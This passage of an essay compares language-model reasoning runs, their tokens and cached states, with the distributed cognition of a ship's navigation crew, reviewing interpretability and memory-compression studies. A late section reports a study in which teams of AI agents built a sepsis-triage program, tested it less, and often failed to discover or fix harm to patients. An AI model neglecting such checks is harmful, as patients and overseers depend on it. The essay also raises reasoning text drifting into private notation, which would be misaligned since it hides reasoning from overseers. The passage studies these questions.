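Dividing by the length of the vector cancels the division by i. The query at cell 3 then perfectly matches the keys from earlier visits to cell 3 and no others. So in this construction, the tokens supply the serial steps and the cached states serve as the tape.

That transformer is somewhat idealised. Its heads use saturated attention, which divides attention equally among the best-matching positions and ignores the rest. A position cannot attend to itself, and each layer can normalise a selected part of its input. The upper limits do not depend on these assumptions. Real models use the exponential weighting shown earlier, although Kolaitis and Sengupta note that this weighting can imitate most kinds of all-or-nothing attention.

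A chain of thought provably helps a model with fixed precision, because the cup problem lies outside AC⁰ and a linear number of steps solves it. With logarithmic precision, the gain from a linear number of steps is less certain because it depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ circuits cannot solve the cup problem. Merrill and Sabharwal could not name any concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of steps helps.

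In their August 2026 survey, Kolaitis and Sengupta treat the extra power of chains of thought as established, but describe the formal abilities of transformers as at best partly understood. Small changes to a transformer's design, such as its precision or type of attention, can change the result a lot. The theorems also allow inputs of any length, whereas real models have a limit, perhaps 256,000 tokens. The theorems are best read as showing how the number of steps must grow with the problem, and can't be used to determine that a particular model needs 40 tokens for a particular sum.

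### Are the tokens the only carrier of state?

Levy and colleagues hold that only the text carries information between steps, because the model could recompute its cached states from the text.

Pakniyat starts from the same mathematics and gives the cache a much larger role. Let X_n be all the keys and values for the first n tokens, w the next token, and z the scores that determine the probabilities for the token after that. Then

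$$X_{n+1} = \varphi(X_n, w), \qquad z = \eta(X_n, w)$$

With the cache and the newest token, the network produces the same output as it would by processing the whole text again, so it no longer needs the earlier text. In control theory, a system's internal state is whatever summarizes the past in this way.

The two claims are compatible but use the word "carry" differently. The text determines the cache, and the cache and the newest token together determine what happens next. If somebody changes "30,000" to "40,000" in the stored text just before the model writes 15, but leaves the cache alone, the model will still write 15 because the next pass doesn't read the stored text. If the cache is then cleared and rebuilt from the edited text, the model should write 20. So the text contains everything needed to continue, as Levy and colleagues say, but in a machine with a cache the next step gets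 nearly all of it from the cached states.

Their argument also assumes that the whole text is still available, but some newer systems discard most of it. In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models to divide their reasoning into blocks and write a short summary after each one. In the training data, a block averages about 1,150 tokens and a summary about 194. Once a summary is finished, the system deletes the block's keys and values, so later steps can read the summary but not the block. However, the network computed the summary's keys and values while the block was still available.

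This allowed a test with Qwen3-8B on the 30 problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. In the comparison condition, the system emptied the cache after each summary and recomputed it from the question and the summaries alone. This changed the summary's keys and values but not its words. Accuracy fell from 66.1 to 50.8 percent.

The first figure comes from 64 attempts at each problem and the second from only 8, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap, which is more than four times its standard error if we treat the attempts as independent. We can't easily tell how much of the drop comes from lost information, because the model had learned to work with summaries whose cached states came from the full block and had no practice with recomputed ones. A model trained from the start to rely on the words alone might write fuller summaries and lose less.

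A second experiment shows that the cached states hold this information. Kontonis and colleagues inserted a random five-digit passcode, unrelated to the summaries, into one block of a reasoning text. They trained a small network, called a probe, to recover the digits from the summaries' cached states. For the summary of that block, the probe got 60 to 70 percent of the digits right, compared with 10 percent for guessing. For the next summary, which the model produced after the block was gone, it got 26.7 percent right with Qwen3-8B and 23.0 percent with the larger Qwen3-32B. For the summary before the block, it did no better than guessing.

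The signal in the second summary also appeared where expected, in the later layers. Information from the block had to reach it in at least two moves, through the first summary, and each move goes up a layer. In Qwen3-8B, the probe recovered only 10.8 percent of the digits from the fourth layer but 26.5 percent from the last. A probe shows only that information is present, and a random passcode was of no use to the model, so the drop in accuracy is better evidence that the model uses what the cached states hold.

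This limits Levy and colleagues' claim, though it doesn't refute it for an ordinary run, in which every token stays in the context. When a system deletes old text but keeps states that the network computed from it, the remaining text is no longer enough to rebuild those states.

### Cached states that no text produced

A cache can be trained instead of computed from a text. Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, wanted to use less memory to answer many questions about the same long document. Normally the model processes the document and keeps a key and a value for each token in every layer, which takes 84 gigabytes for a 128,000-token document and a model with 70 billion weights. The researchers instead trained the keys and values of a much smaller cache, which they call a cartridge, in the way one normally trains weights, while keeping the model's own weights frozen.

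Cartridges trained to predict the document's next token memorised it perfectly in 107 times less memory, but were little use for any other kind of question. Eyuboglu and colleagues instead had the model write and answer questions about the document, then trained the cartridge until the model's predictions matched those it made with the document in its context. On difficult tests, the model did as well with these cartridges as with the full document, using 38.6 times less memory. One cartridge replaced a 484,000-token textbook, although the model could otherwise handle only 128,000 tokens.

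A cartridge's trained vectors stand for a document, but the network didn't compute them by reading it, and there may be no sequence of tokens that would produce them. So whether a cache can be rebuilt from text depends on how it was made, not on what a cache is or how later steps use it. Levy and colleagues could fairly reply that they were describing the tokens a model writes as it reasons, whereas a cartridge is trained separately before the run begins.

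In *HybridThinker* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a model reasons in ordinary text, and the system inserts nine special memory tokens after each thought. The tokens are the same every time, so any information they carry about the thought is in the keys and values that the network computes for them, not in their text. These keys and values do carry such information because the network attends to the thought when it computes them. The system deletes the thought itself three thoughts later.

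On four reasoning tests, the version built on Qwen2.5-7B averaged 68.8 percent, the same as a version that kept everything, and the version built on Llama3.1-8B averaged 67.0 percent against 69.0. The Qwen tie is partly luck, because a higher score on graduate-level science questions (48.0 percent against 37.4) helped offset a lower one on a set of varied reasoning puzzles (73.1 against 81.0). An earlier method that deleted each thought immediately averaged 62.9 percent. Compressed cached states can evidently carry much of a line of reasoning, but it helps to keep the latest thoughts in full.

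### Work done in advance

The network computes the keys and values at a position before the tokens that follow are generated. It could compute only what helps predict the next token, and later steps would use whatever results are there. Or it could also compute something that doesn't help predict the next token but will help with a later one.

In 2024, Wilson Wu, John Morris and Lionel Levine tried to distinguish these possibilities in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* They compared ordinary training with "myopic" training, in which an error on a later token cannot change how the network processes an earlier one. Myopic training therefore doesn't reward a model for preparing for later tokens. On an artificial task that rewarded early preparation, the ordinary model clearly prepared. On natural text, a small model lost little from myopic training, which suggests that computation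 that helps predict the next token is mostly useful for later tokens too. Larger models showed more signs of preparation.

The best-known example of preparation is from Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Internal features for two possible rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit", were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature there, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit", and when they added a feature for "green", it wrote one ending in "green".

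This experiment isolates the effect of the cached states. The researchers changed the network's internal activity at the line break without changing the text, and the rest of the line came out differently. So the later steps were using information from the line break that a reader could not have found in the text, rather than only working out the rhyme from the first line when the model reached the last word. A couplet is short, though, so the plan had to last for only a handful of tokens.

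In *Beyond Speedup*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2026) used cached states to estimate whether a model's answer to a mathematics problem was right. On both models they tried, this worked better than using the probabilities of the tokens the model had written. This is further evidence that the cache is informative, but not that the model's later steps use that information.

### Which parts of the reasoning later steps need

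Paul Bogdan and colleagues asked in *Thought Anchors* (2025) which sentences in a chain of thought matter most. They stopped a reasoning model just before a sentence, let it continue 100 times, and checked how much the final answers changed when it wrote something different in place of that sentence. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step tended to matter more than sentences that carried out a calculation. This method tests the combined effect of the chosen tokens and everything that follows from them. Bogdan and colleagues also blocked attention to individual sentences, which leaves the words in place but removes access to their cached states.

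Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Thinking-Token Selection for Efficient Reasoning in Large Reasoning Models*, scored each reasoning token by the total attention it received from the final answer's tokens. When they kept only the question and about the top-scoring 30 percent of reasoning tokens, then asked for the answer straight away, the model was almost as accurate as with all of them. Keeping a random selection gave much lower accuracy. In one trace of more than 12,000 tokens, only 21.1 percent scored above the mean, though that figure alone proves little because most items in any very uneven distribution are below the mean.

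They did this after the reasoning was complete, so the other 70 percent were not necessarily useless. A discarded token may have been essential to producing one they kept. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Crystal-KV*, found a pattern that fits this. The entries that the answer relied on most got attention on and off until the end of the reasoning. Those it relied on least got a lot of attention from the next few tokens, then much less. By deleting entries once attention to them had faded, Wang and colleagues reached 105 percent of the full cache's accuracy on long problems with a cache 10 percent as large. They think that some old entries mislead the model, which would explain the higher accuracy.

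Which entries remain matters a great deal. Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues (2025), in *Hold Onto That Thought*, compared several rules for deleting entries during reasoning. The table gives the accuracy of one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on grade-school math problems. With its full cache, the model got 70 percent right.

| Entries the rule keeps | Accuracy with 128 entries | Accuracy with 512 entries |
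|---|---|---|
| Those that recent tokens attend to most (SnapKV-D) | 72% | 72% |
| Those with the most attention so far, and the latest (H2O) | 37% | 61% |
| The first few and the latest (StreamingLLM) | 6% | 56% |
| Those with the smallest key vectors (KNorm) | 0% | 28% |

Liu and colleagues used samples of 100 questions, so the difference between 72 and 70 percent is too small to be meaningful, but the difference between 72 and 0 percent, with the same cache size, is clearly meaningful. They also found that a very small cache could make the model write more. The model may have been using new tokens to work out again what it had lost from the cache, but longer outputs have other possible causes.

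Deletion studies alone can't separate the two channels. A later step takes in only the newest token directly and reads each earlier token through that token's cached keys and values. Deleting those keys and values removes the model's access to both the token and anything else the network stored with it. To isolate the effect of the cached states, an experimenter has to keep the words fixed and change the states, as in the experiments on summaries and rhymes.

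### Reasoning text that makes no sense

Experiments can also test whether changing the words of the reasoning makes the answers worse. Levy and colleagues cite several studies in which models learned to write irrelevant reasoning and still answered correctly. In one of them, from 2025, Kaya Stechly and colleagues trained transformers to solve mazes. Some learned from correct records of a search for the way through. Others learned from records that belonged to different mazes, so the reasoning they wrote was unrelated to the maze they were solving. The second group found correct paths about as often as the first, and sometimes more often.

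This result counts against the view that a chain of thought works because each written step is a premise for the next. These models evidently did not get the right answers from the meaning a person would read in the intermediate tokens. It is less clear how they did get them. The extra tokens may have given the network more room for computation, whatever they meant. The network may also have solved much of the maze in its cached states, without needing the steps it wrote. These models were trained only on mazes, with nonsense as the target, so the result shows what is possible but not how a general-purpose model normally reasons.

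Another possibility is that the tokens mean something to the model that they do not mean to us. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, in which each number depends on all those before it:

$$C_n = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} C_i\, C_{n-1-i}$$

A program could instead write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, subtracting 10 from each entry whenever it reads one and adding 10 to each new result. Every entry would look wrong to a reader, but the program would use all of them, so correcting one would make the answer wrong.

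Changing a token and checking whether the answer changes can show that later steps depend on the token, but not how they use it. If the answer stays the same, the model may still rely on the information in that token, because the cached states of another, unaltered token may hold the same information.

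## Comparing a crew with a sequence of token steps

In the simplest version of the comparison, each token step corresponds to a sailor, and the text and cached states correspond to the speech, logs and charts that sailors use to pass on their results. *Channels and Substrates* (2026), a paper on distributed cognition and data analysis in physical spaces, notes a "suggestive parallel" with language models, because context matters so much to both. Nobody seems to have tested that parallel feature by feature.

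### Passing states between media

A bearing moves from a scale to a sailor's speech, then to the log and the chart. When a language model generates text, a result can move from the vectors inside one forward pass into the cache or a token, and from there into later passes. So representational states move between media, as Hutchins's definition of computation requires.

The crew gains more from each change of medium, however. When the crew plots three bearings as lines on a chart, they can see at a glance whether the bearings agree, which they can't do from three numbers in a log. In the cockpit, when the second pilot says "five knots fast", the flying pilot hears the information instead of having to look at the dial. The closest equivalent in a model's run is a change of notation, such as rewriting a word problem as an equation to make the next step easier. But the sentence and the equation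 are both strings of tokens, and the same network reads both, so the model shares this feature of the crew only in part.

A run can also leave out states that a crew must include. Levy and colleagues imagine a program that computes the Catalan numbers two at a time and writes down only the second of each pair, so its record would begin 1, 5, 42. It recomputes the missing numbers whenever it needs them. A plotter can't recompute a bearing that nobody reported.

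A further question is why anyone should be able to read the tokens. In *Cognition, Distributed*, Hutchins discusses the idea that words divide the world into discrete categories because people have to send complicated representations through a narrow channel. Hutchins and Brian Hazlehurst tested a related idea with small simulated neural networks. The networks developed short, conventional sequences of symbols only when their representations had to both match the world and be shared with other networks.

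A run also has a narrow channel, since each step adds one token. But the same network writes and reads the tokens, so the loop does not require a code that anyone else could follow. Reasoning text might therefore drift towards a private notation when training rewards only the final answer. Levy and colleagues suggest that it might not drift far, because the model has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which may favour steps that work roughly the way they read.

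### How long each medium lasts

Durability carries over better than any other feature of the crew or the cockpit:

| How long it lasts | Ship or cockpit | Run |
|---|---|---|
| Moments | A spoken number | The top layer's output, which has no further use once it has determined the choice of a token |
| One task | The speed bugs, set for one landing | The text and the cached states |
| Many tasks | The printed speed cards | The weights |

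When a pilot slides a speed bug to a new speed, the old setting disappears, whereas a language model in an ordinary run only adds to its text. If the model writes 40,000 by mistake and then corrects it to 30,000, both numbers remain, and later steps can attend to either.

The other difference is how each system finds information. Hutchins describes the aircraft's weight as a filter on the booklet of speed cards. Once a pilot has opened the booklet to the right page, nobody needs to search it again during the flight. A model's attention, however, repeats its search at every token step. The model can make the search easier by restating an important result near the end of the text, but it still has to find that copy each time.

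### Who sees what, and who does what

A bearing taker can do the job without knowing where the ship is. A token step, by contrast, normally has the whole text available, including the question and every intermediate result, so an ordinary run has no close counterpart to the crew's partial views.

The cache contains something a little like the sailors' partial views. The keys and values at each position reflect only the text up to that position. If a long document comes before the question about it, the network processes the document without any information about the question. But the newest step can read all of these limited results together, whereas a sailor at one alidade cannot look through the other. Later steps do have a partial view in systems that engineers have built to delete old reasoning.

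The division of labour is weaker still. Different steps do different things, and Bogdan and colleagues' experiments distinguished sentences that plan from sentences that calculate. But these differences come from the text, because every step uses the same weights. Swapping the networks behind two token steps would therefore change nothing, whereas swapping a crew's recorder and a bearing taker might spoil a fix.

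Sailors also differ in rank. Giere, in *Scientific Cognition as Distributed Cognition*, counts the ship's social structure as part of the cognitive system because the navigator must be able to give orders to the people taking the sightings. Early token steps may produce a plan that later steps follow, but they have no authority over the later steps, which can produce text saying the plan was wrong.

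A crew can also do several things at once. At 10 knots a ship covers about 340 yards a minute. If one person took three bearings 20 seconds apart, the ship would move more than 110 yards between sightings, so the lines might not meet at one point even if every reading was perfect. Two bearing takers can shorten the delay. Giere thinks no single person could do all the team's work in the time available.

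Token steps run one at a time because each needs the token the previous step produced. For most questions, this makes the answer slower but no less accurate, since a problem such as multiplication does not change while the model works on it. It also means that no step can interrupt another. The experienced sailor who saw a novice marking off the wrong distances could object before the novice had finished, but a later token step can respond only to what is already in the text.

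An ordinary run of a language model resembles one person navigating a ship alone much more than it resembles the team that brings the ship into harbour. Seifert and Hutchins explain that one person does the navigation alone for most of a voyage. That person does each job in turn and has access to the whole record.

### Catching errors with the same weights

On the ship, whoever receives a wrong number has usually done the job of the person who produced it, so their knowledge overlaps. In a language model's run, the overlap is complete, because every step uses the same weights and can read any earlier token.

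Sailors in different jobs think about a bearing in different ways, so one may notice what another has missed. A language model uses the same network at every token step, so if it makes a mistake because of something it learned wrongly, it will probably fail to detect the mistake later for the same reason.

A simple model shows how much this can matter. Let p be the chance that a number is wrong, and let s be the share of wrong numbers that the checker can never recognise because it has the same blind spot. For the rest, let m be the chance that one check misses the error. After k checks, the chance that a number is wrong and nobody has noticed is

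$$p\,\big[s + (1-s)\,m^k\big]$$

Take invented values of 4 percent for p and 10 percent for m. With no shared blind spots, one check leaves 0.4 percent of the numbers wrong and unnoticed. If the checker shares half of the blind spots, one check leaves 2.2 percent, and further checks can't bring that below 2 percent. The model treats the checks as otherwise independent, which favours the run.

During a run, a model can get a new perspective on a result by changing the calculation. Suppose it has found that a ship covering 1,500 yards in 3 minutes is doing 15 knots. It can then work backwards by multiplying 15 by 2,000 yards to get 30,000 yards an hour, which is 1,500 yards in 3 minutes. Like the third line on the chart, this extra calculation checks the answer by arriving at a result that was already known.

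The check fails if both directions depend on the same wrong fact. If the model uses the land mile of 1,760 yards, it will get about 17 knots, and working backwards with the same mile will still give 1,500 yards. The pilots have the same problem when they open the booklet at the wrong page, because every copy of the speeds then matches the wrong card.

Seifert and Hutchins point out that a navigation team has to train its own replacements while it works, and that its members learn from their own corrected mistakes and from other people's, though a bare complaint teaches very little. In a language model's run, a correction can help later steps, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so the next run starts without the lesson unless somebody saves it in a file or uses it in later training. Knowledge therefore overlaps more fully between the steps of a run than between the members of a crew, but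 the overlap gives the run only part of the protection it gives the crew.

### Organisation without a designer

When the gyrocompass failed, the sailors arrived at an efficient way of sharing the additions, though nobody had planned all of it. Nobody fully plans how a language model organises a run either. Levy and colleagues note that some training methods reward only the final answer and put no specific constraints on the reasoning tokens. With these methods, nobody specifies which intermediate results the model should write down, or in what order. How a model selects what to write remains an open question.

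However, a model learns most of the coordination between its steps in training, before the run begins. On the ship, several people adjusted to one another during the task, and this produced a new division of labour. A model may abandon one method and try another, but it does this by extending the same text with the same weights.

In *Science as socially distributed cognition*, Brown doubts that Hutchins's framework suits laboratories. The standard examples involve changing situations, but the analysis treats the organisation and tools as more or less fixed, and in a laboratory both can change during the work. A language model's run fits the framework easily in this respect, because its weights, vocabulary and loop all stay the same. The run resembles the gyrocompass case in having no designer, but it lacks the reorganisation by members that made that case so striking.

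### A crew inside one forward pass

A defender of the comparison could reply that the sailors should be matched with the parts of the network, which divide the labour within each pass, rather than with token steps.

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. The heads in a layer work at the same time, each with its own weights. Each head can use only part of the information in the vectors it reads, because its queries, keys and values hold far fewer numbers than those vectors. Some heads have recognisable functions, such as the "induction heads" that Anthropic researchers described in 2022. These look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it.

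Many newer models also contain expert sub-networks, and use only a few of them for each token. In Mixtral, which Mistral AI released in 2023, a small component called a router picks two of eight experts in every layer. If the picks were random, two token steps would share no experts in a given layer slightly more than half the time. Every step draws on the same fixed set of weights, but consecutive steps may use different parts of it. The name "expert" can mislead, because Mistral's researchers looked for experts that specialised in particular subjects and found no obvious pattern.

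If attention heads and experts are the sailors, a forward pass is like a whole fix cycle, and the token it adds is like the position the plotter marks. A run is a long series of fixes by the same crew, each relying on the chart left by the earlier ones. This comparison is better than treating each step as one sailor, because it includes specialised parts that work at the same time, each with a partial view.

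Treating attention heads as the crew also changes what the text does. Heads pass vectors to one another, so the text connects one cycle of their work to the next instead of connecting crew members. The heads lack the overlapping experience that helps sailors recognise one another's mistakes, because no head has previously done another's job.

The reply also proves less than it seems to, because Hutchins, following Minsky, already treats one person's cognition as distributed. Hutchins (2013) goes further in *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition*, saying that there is always some way to see a process as distributed. A brain, for example, is a distributed system of neurons. By this standard a single sailor is a distributed system too, so finding many parts inside a forward pass cannot show that a run is more like a crew than like one person. Evidence about what particular parts do, and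 what happens when they fail, would be more informative.

Engineers can also divide work among separate networks. Buckner, in *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, proposes treating a language model as one component among several, playing a role like inner speech in people. In one of Buckner's examples, the image generator Taming Transformers, one network turns pictures into a vocabulary of visual parts, a transformer learns how the parts fit together, and a third network turns the arrangement back into a picture. These components have different designs and pass on different kinds of state, so they resemble a crew more closely than a series of identical token steps does. The shortcomings of language models that Buckner lists apply mainly to early models such as GPT-3, but the proposal does not depend on all of them.

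### Multiplying 456 by 789 on paper

A distributed cognitive system can have just one person in it. Giere illustrates this with an example from *Parallel Distributed Processing*, a two-volume work on neural networks that David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their colleagues published in 1986. Few people can multiply 456 by 789 in their heads, but many can do it on paper:

$$456 \times 789 = 4{,}104 + 36{,}480 + 319{,}200 = 359{,}784$$

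To get the first of the three products, the person multiplies 9 by 6, writes the 4 of 54 and carries the 5. Next, 9 times 5 is 45, and adding the carried 5 makes 50, so the person writes 0 and carries 5 again. Finally, 9 times 4 is 36, and adding the carried 5 makes 41. The person has to set out the numbers, do the operations in the right order, and remember the products of single digits. According to Giere, the person and the written figures together form the system that does the multiplication.

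The 1986 group wanted to explain how people could do mathematics and logic if their brains were networks that mainly recognise patterns. Brown reports that they suspected the answer was our ability to create "physical representations that we can manipulate in simple ways". This explanation applies to a language model's run more directly than anything in the account of the ship's crew, because a transformer is also a neural network and can do long calculations by writing down the results of short ones.

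As in a run, one worker in the example does every step and can see the whole record. The example also shows that a run can be a distributed system without a division of labour between members. Giere criticises the sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina for overlooking this possibility. She uses "distributed cognition" for large physics experiments but not for molecular biology, where one person may work with one instrument.

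The person may keep the carried 5 in mind without writing it down, much as a model may keep an intermediate result in its cached states. If the person forgets it, they can work it out again from the figures on the page, which for the third digit means repeating the two products before it. A model's ordinary cached states can likewise be recomputed from the record of tokens.

People also have memories that a page of figures could not restore. If somebody takes the paper away, the person will still remember doing a multiplication and perhaps some of the digits. A bare language model has no comparable memory. Buckner gives the example of a chatbot that may answer angrily when insulted, but is no longer affected by the insult once it is gone from the prompt.

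The example also doesn't show how strict the order of a run is. A person can write a small carry above a column, cross out a digit, or leave a gap and return to it, but the model has to put its next token at the end. The model also uses a fixed number of layers to compute each token, while a person who finds 9 times 8 difficult can take longer before writing anything.

### The solver whose memory resets

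Levy and colleagues' whiteboard analogy is closer to a run in these respects. The solver's memory returns to the same starting state every ten seconds, just as every token step starts with the same weights. The ten-second limit represents the fixed number of layers, and the rule of one word per visit represents the choice of one token.

Levy and colleagues object to calling a chain of thought a scratchpad, because people use scratchpads to supplement their own memories, whereas in their view a model has only its tokens. Person and solver therefore differ most over whether anything private survives between one mark and the next. Neither captures all the relevant facts:

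| Fact about a run | Person multiplying on paper | Solver at the whiteboard |
|---|---|---|
| The same worker does every step | Captured | Captured |
| Each step has a fixed limit on its depth | Hidden | Captured |
| Later steps use stored internal results | Captured in part, by the carry | Hidden |
| An ordinary run can continue from its text alone | Hidden, because the person also remembers | Captured |
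| Many parts work at once within a step | Hidden | Hidden |

The whiteboard comparison leaves out the cache, since each visit starts with only what is on the board. The omission matters because the experiments on rhymes and deleted reasoning showed that changing the cached states can change what the model does next, even when the words stay the same.

The analogy would hold if, on each visit, the solver also pinned up a sheet of rough working beside the new word, and could read the older sheets but not alter them. The sheets would stand for the cached states. In an ordinary run, the solver could reproduce any lost sheet from the words that were on the board when it was made. In a system that erases old words but keeps later sheets, those sheets might hold information that is no longer on the board.

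Even with this addition, the analogy has a person in the room on every visit, so it assumes that something in each step understands the problem. Nobody has shown that this is true of a forward pass. The paper example has the same drawback, and so does the crew whenever a sailor stands for a token step, but the crew does show how a system can produce a result that none of its parts works out alone.

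### Teams of AI agents

Many current systems let a language model use files, search tools and other programs. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes these additions as building a larger cognitive system around the model. Looking something up, for instance, replaces recall with recognition, much as a speed bug replaces recall with a judgment of distance. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls this moving cognition from the model to the system, and adds that people can inspect what has been moved. Such an agent uses a greater variety of media than a model running without tools, but it still has no colleagues.

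*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of AI agents. In its two programming tasks, one agent managed the project, divided the work into eight parts, and gave each part to a different agent. The agents worked at the same time and shared a folder of files. They could not read one another's reasoning, so they shared information only through files, task instructions and, in some versions, messages.

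This arrangement has partial views, a division of labour and simultaneous work, all of which an ordinary run lacks. Yet all the agents in a team ran on the same model, so separate contexts and assignments are enough to create a division of labour even when the weights are identical. A single run has no such division largely because every step continues the same text.

One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis. Catching 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95 percent target, would cost at least $1,445 per patient, even with no false alarms. A program that kept to the budget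 could treat only 14 patients and would miss at least half the cases, so the agents had to choose which goal to give up.

Teams caught fewer sepsis cases than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 but only about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. In the other programming task, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

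Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, group members' tendency to leave a problem for somebody else. Teams were less likely to test the finished program or discover that it was harming patients, and less likely to try to fix it when they did discover the harm. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. Adjusting for testing, discovery and attempted fixes reduced the difference to 4 points, which was no longer statistically significant.

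That adjustment cannot prove what caused the gap, because runs with more testing may have differed in other ways. Another Claude model labelled the transcripts with access to each run's result, although it had to support every label with a quotation. The same explanation worked less well for the recommender. The interventions are better evidence. Telling the manager to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system raised the average sepsis score by 26 points, and adding a written safety specification brought the gain to 32 points. Neither reviews by other agents nor a group chat reliably helped.

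These results complicate the usual explanation for a crew's reliability. The agents shared all their weights, so they had even more knowledge in common than sailors do, but they still let problems pass. Seifert and Hutchins observed that each sailor seemed to take responsibility for any part of the process he could contribute to. Career paths explain why sailors can recognise one another's mistakes but not why they act on them, and the AI teams often didn't act.

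The agent responsible for safety is roughly like the ship's evaluator, who watches for errors and does none of the calculations. But in the programming tasks, that agent was also one of the eight programmers. A third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, had a closer equivalent in an ethics lead who was outside the normal chain of delegation. With Opus 4.1, teams with an ethics lead scored higher on ethics than a single agent did.

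A team of agents is clearly more like a harbour crew than a sequence of token steps is. Hutchins reserves the term "collective intelligence" for systems whose units are complete, autonomous agents, and the members of these teams come much closer to that than forward passes do. But the agents mostly kept to a division of labour that a manager had designed in advance, whereas the sailors' actual division of labour looked little like the official one. The agents also probably share more blind spots than a group of sailors would.

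If each agent corresponds to a sailor, a single run corresponds to one sailor working with notes. Diffusion of responsibility in Srinivasan and colleagues' sense cannot arise in a single run, because there is no other agent to do the work.

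## Where the boundary of a cognitive system lies

Comparing a run with a crew assumes that a run is one system. It might instead be a series of separate systems, one for each token step, or one episode in the operation of a larger system, the model. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have proposed several tests for where a cognitive system ends, and the four below give different results for both ships and language models.

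### Four tests

The bandwidth criterion puts a system's boundary where dense interaction gives way to sparse interaction. Blomberg traces it to Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, by way of the philosopher John Haugeland. Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, illustrate it with a university. The members of a philosophy department may have offices all over the campus, but they argue at length about whom to hire and then send the dean a short report. The department counts as one component of the university because its members interact densely with each other and only sparsely with the dean. Hutchins seems to mean the same thing by "steep gradients in the density of interaction among media", which he thinks often don't coincide with a person's skin.

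Haugeland used the criterion to argue that the mind has no clear boundary. He got from Berkeley to San Jose by picking the right interstate, staying on it, and getting off at the end, so the road guided him in place of a memorised map. Adams and Maher defend this argument but point out that a bungee jumper and the cord are also tightly coupled, and none of the jumper's thinking takes place in the cord. Dense interaction may show that things form one system, but not that what they do is cognitive.

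Giere developed a different test with a cyclotron, a particle accelerator that he had watched physicists use at Indiana University. He counts the accelerator, the detectors, the computers and the people running the experiment as one cognitive system. The accelerator's electricity comes from a power station that burns coal from the western United States, but Giere excludes a coal mine in Montana from the system. He argues that electricity only makes it possible for the machine to produce any output, whereas the person who keeps the beam steady affects the specific quality of the output. If the laboratory sent its data to a computer in Montana for processing, the system would extend to Montana.

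Giere is sure that anything designed to affect the specific quality of the output, and working as designed, is part of the system. He is inclined to include anything else that actually affects it, even if nobody knows that it does, but doesn't consider this worth arguing over. Both versions of this test include too much. A lighthouse affects where the plotter marks the ship, and somebody designed it to, but it seems odd to call it part of the crew's cognitive system. The test needs a further way to tell a part from an input.

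The philosopher Andy Clark argues in *Reinventing Ourselves* that systems can be separate even when a lot of information flows between them. Computers on a very fast network are still separate machines, because somebody can disconnect each one at a well-defined point and connect another. For Clark, an outside resource becomes part of a cognitive system when a problem-solving routine has developed around it, so that the routine's fine timing depends on the resource being available. He cites a 1997 experiment by Dana Ballard and colleagues in which people copied a pattern of coloured blocks on a screen. They looked at the pattern both before and after picking up a block, apparently because each glance gave them either a colour or a position, but not both. They looked again when they needed to, without memorising the pattern or working out that it would still be there. If they had needed to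 work out each time what the screen could offer them, Clark would say that they were only using it, and that it wasn't part of the cognitive system.

Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, argues that a cognitive system should be integrated and persist over time. A child who learns to walk on one floor later walks on many others. Psychologists want to explain this lasting skill, so they gain little by treating the first floor as part of the system that learned. Similarly, Rupert argues, AI researchers want a diagnostic program that can deal with any patient, so they don't treat the program and one patient as a single system. This reasoning would also exclude the lighthouse from the crew's cognitive system and a user's question from the model's.

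Rupert (2019), in *What Is a Cognitive System?*, turns the demand for integration into a procedure. One lists the mechanisms that have contributed to a subject's intelligent behaviour and forms every possible group of two or more. One then divides each group into two parts, A and B, in every possible way, and for each kind of behaviour estimates

$$P(A \text{ contributes} \mid B \text{ contributes})$$

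The next step is to rank these probabilities and look for a natural gap between the high and low ones. The cognitive system consists of the mechanisms that appear especially often above the gap. For n mechanisms, each kind of behaviour gives 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 1 probabilities. That is 50 for the four visual and motor mechanisms in Rupert's example, but more than 10⁶⁸ for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, so anyone who tried this on a neural network would have to sample them.

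A tool with a single use does badly on this test because it contributes to only one kind of behaviour, while a phone that somebody uses for nearly everything might pass. Clark objected that a brain made of isolated modules would fail the test, but Rupert replies that the mechanisms need not interact. Two modules that never exchange anything can still pass if they regularly contribute to the same behaviour.

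### A narrow link inside the crew

For the crew to count as one system under the bandwidth criterion, its members would have to interact more densely with one another than with the world outside. Blomberg objects that the telephone circuit between the bearing takers and the plotting table is a narrow link inside the supposed system. A bearing in whole degrees has 360 possible values, so it carries at most

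$$\log_2 360 \approx 8.5 \text{ bits}$$

where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Three bearings bring about 25 bits through the telephone every three minutes. By comparison, Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. If we count everything the bearing taker sees, the link to the shore is far wider than the link to the rest of the crew.

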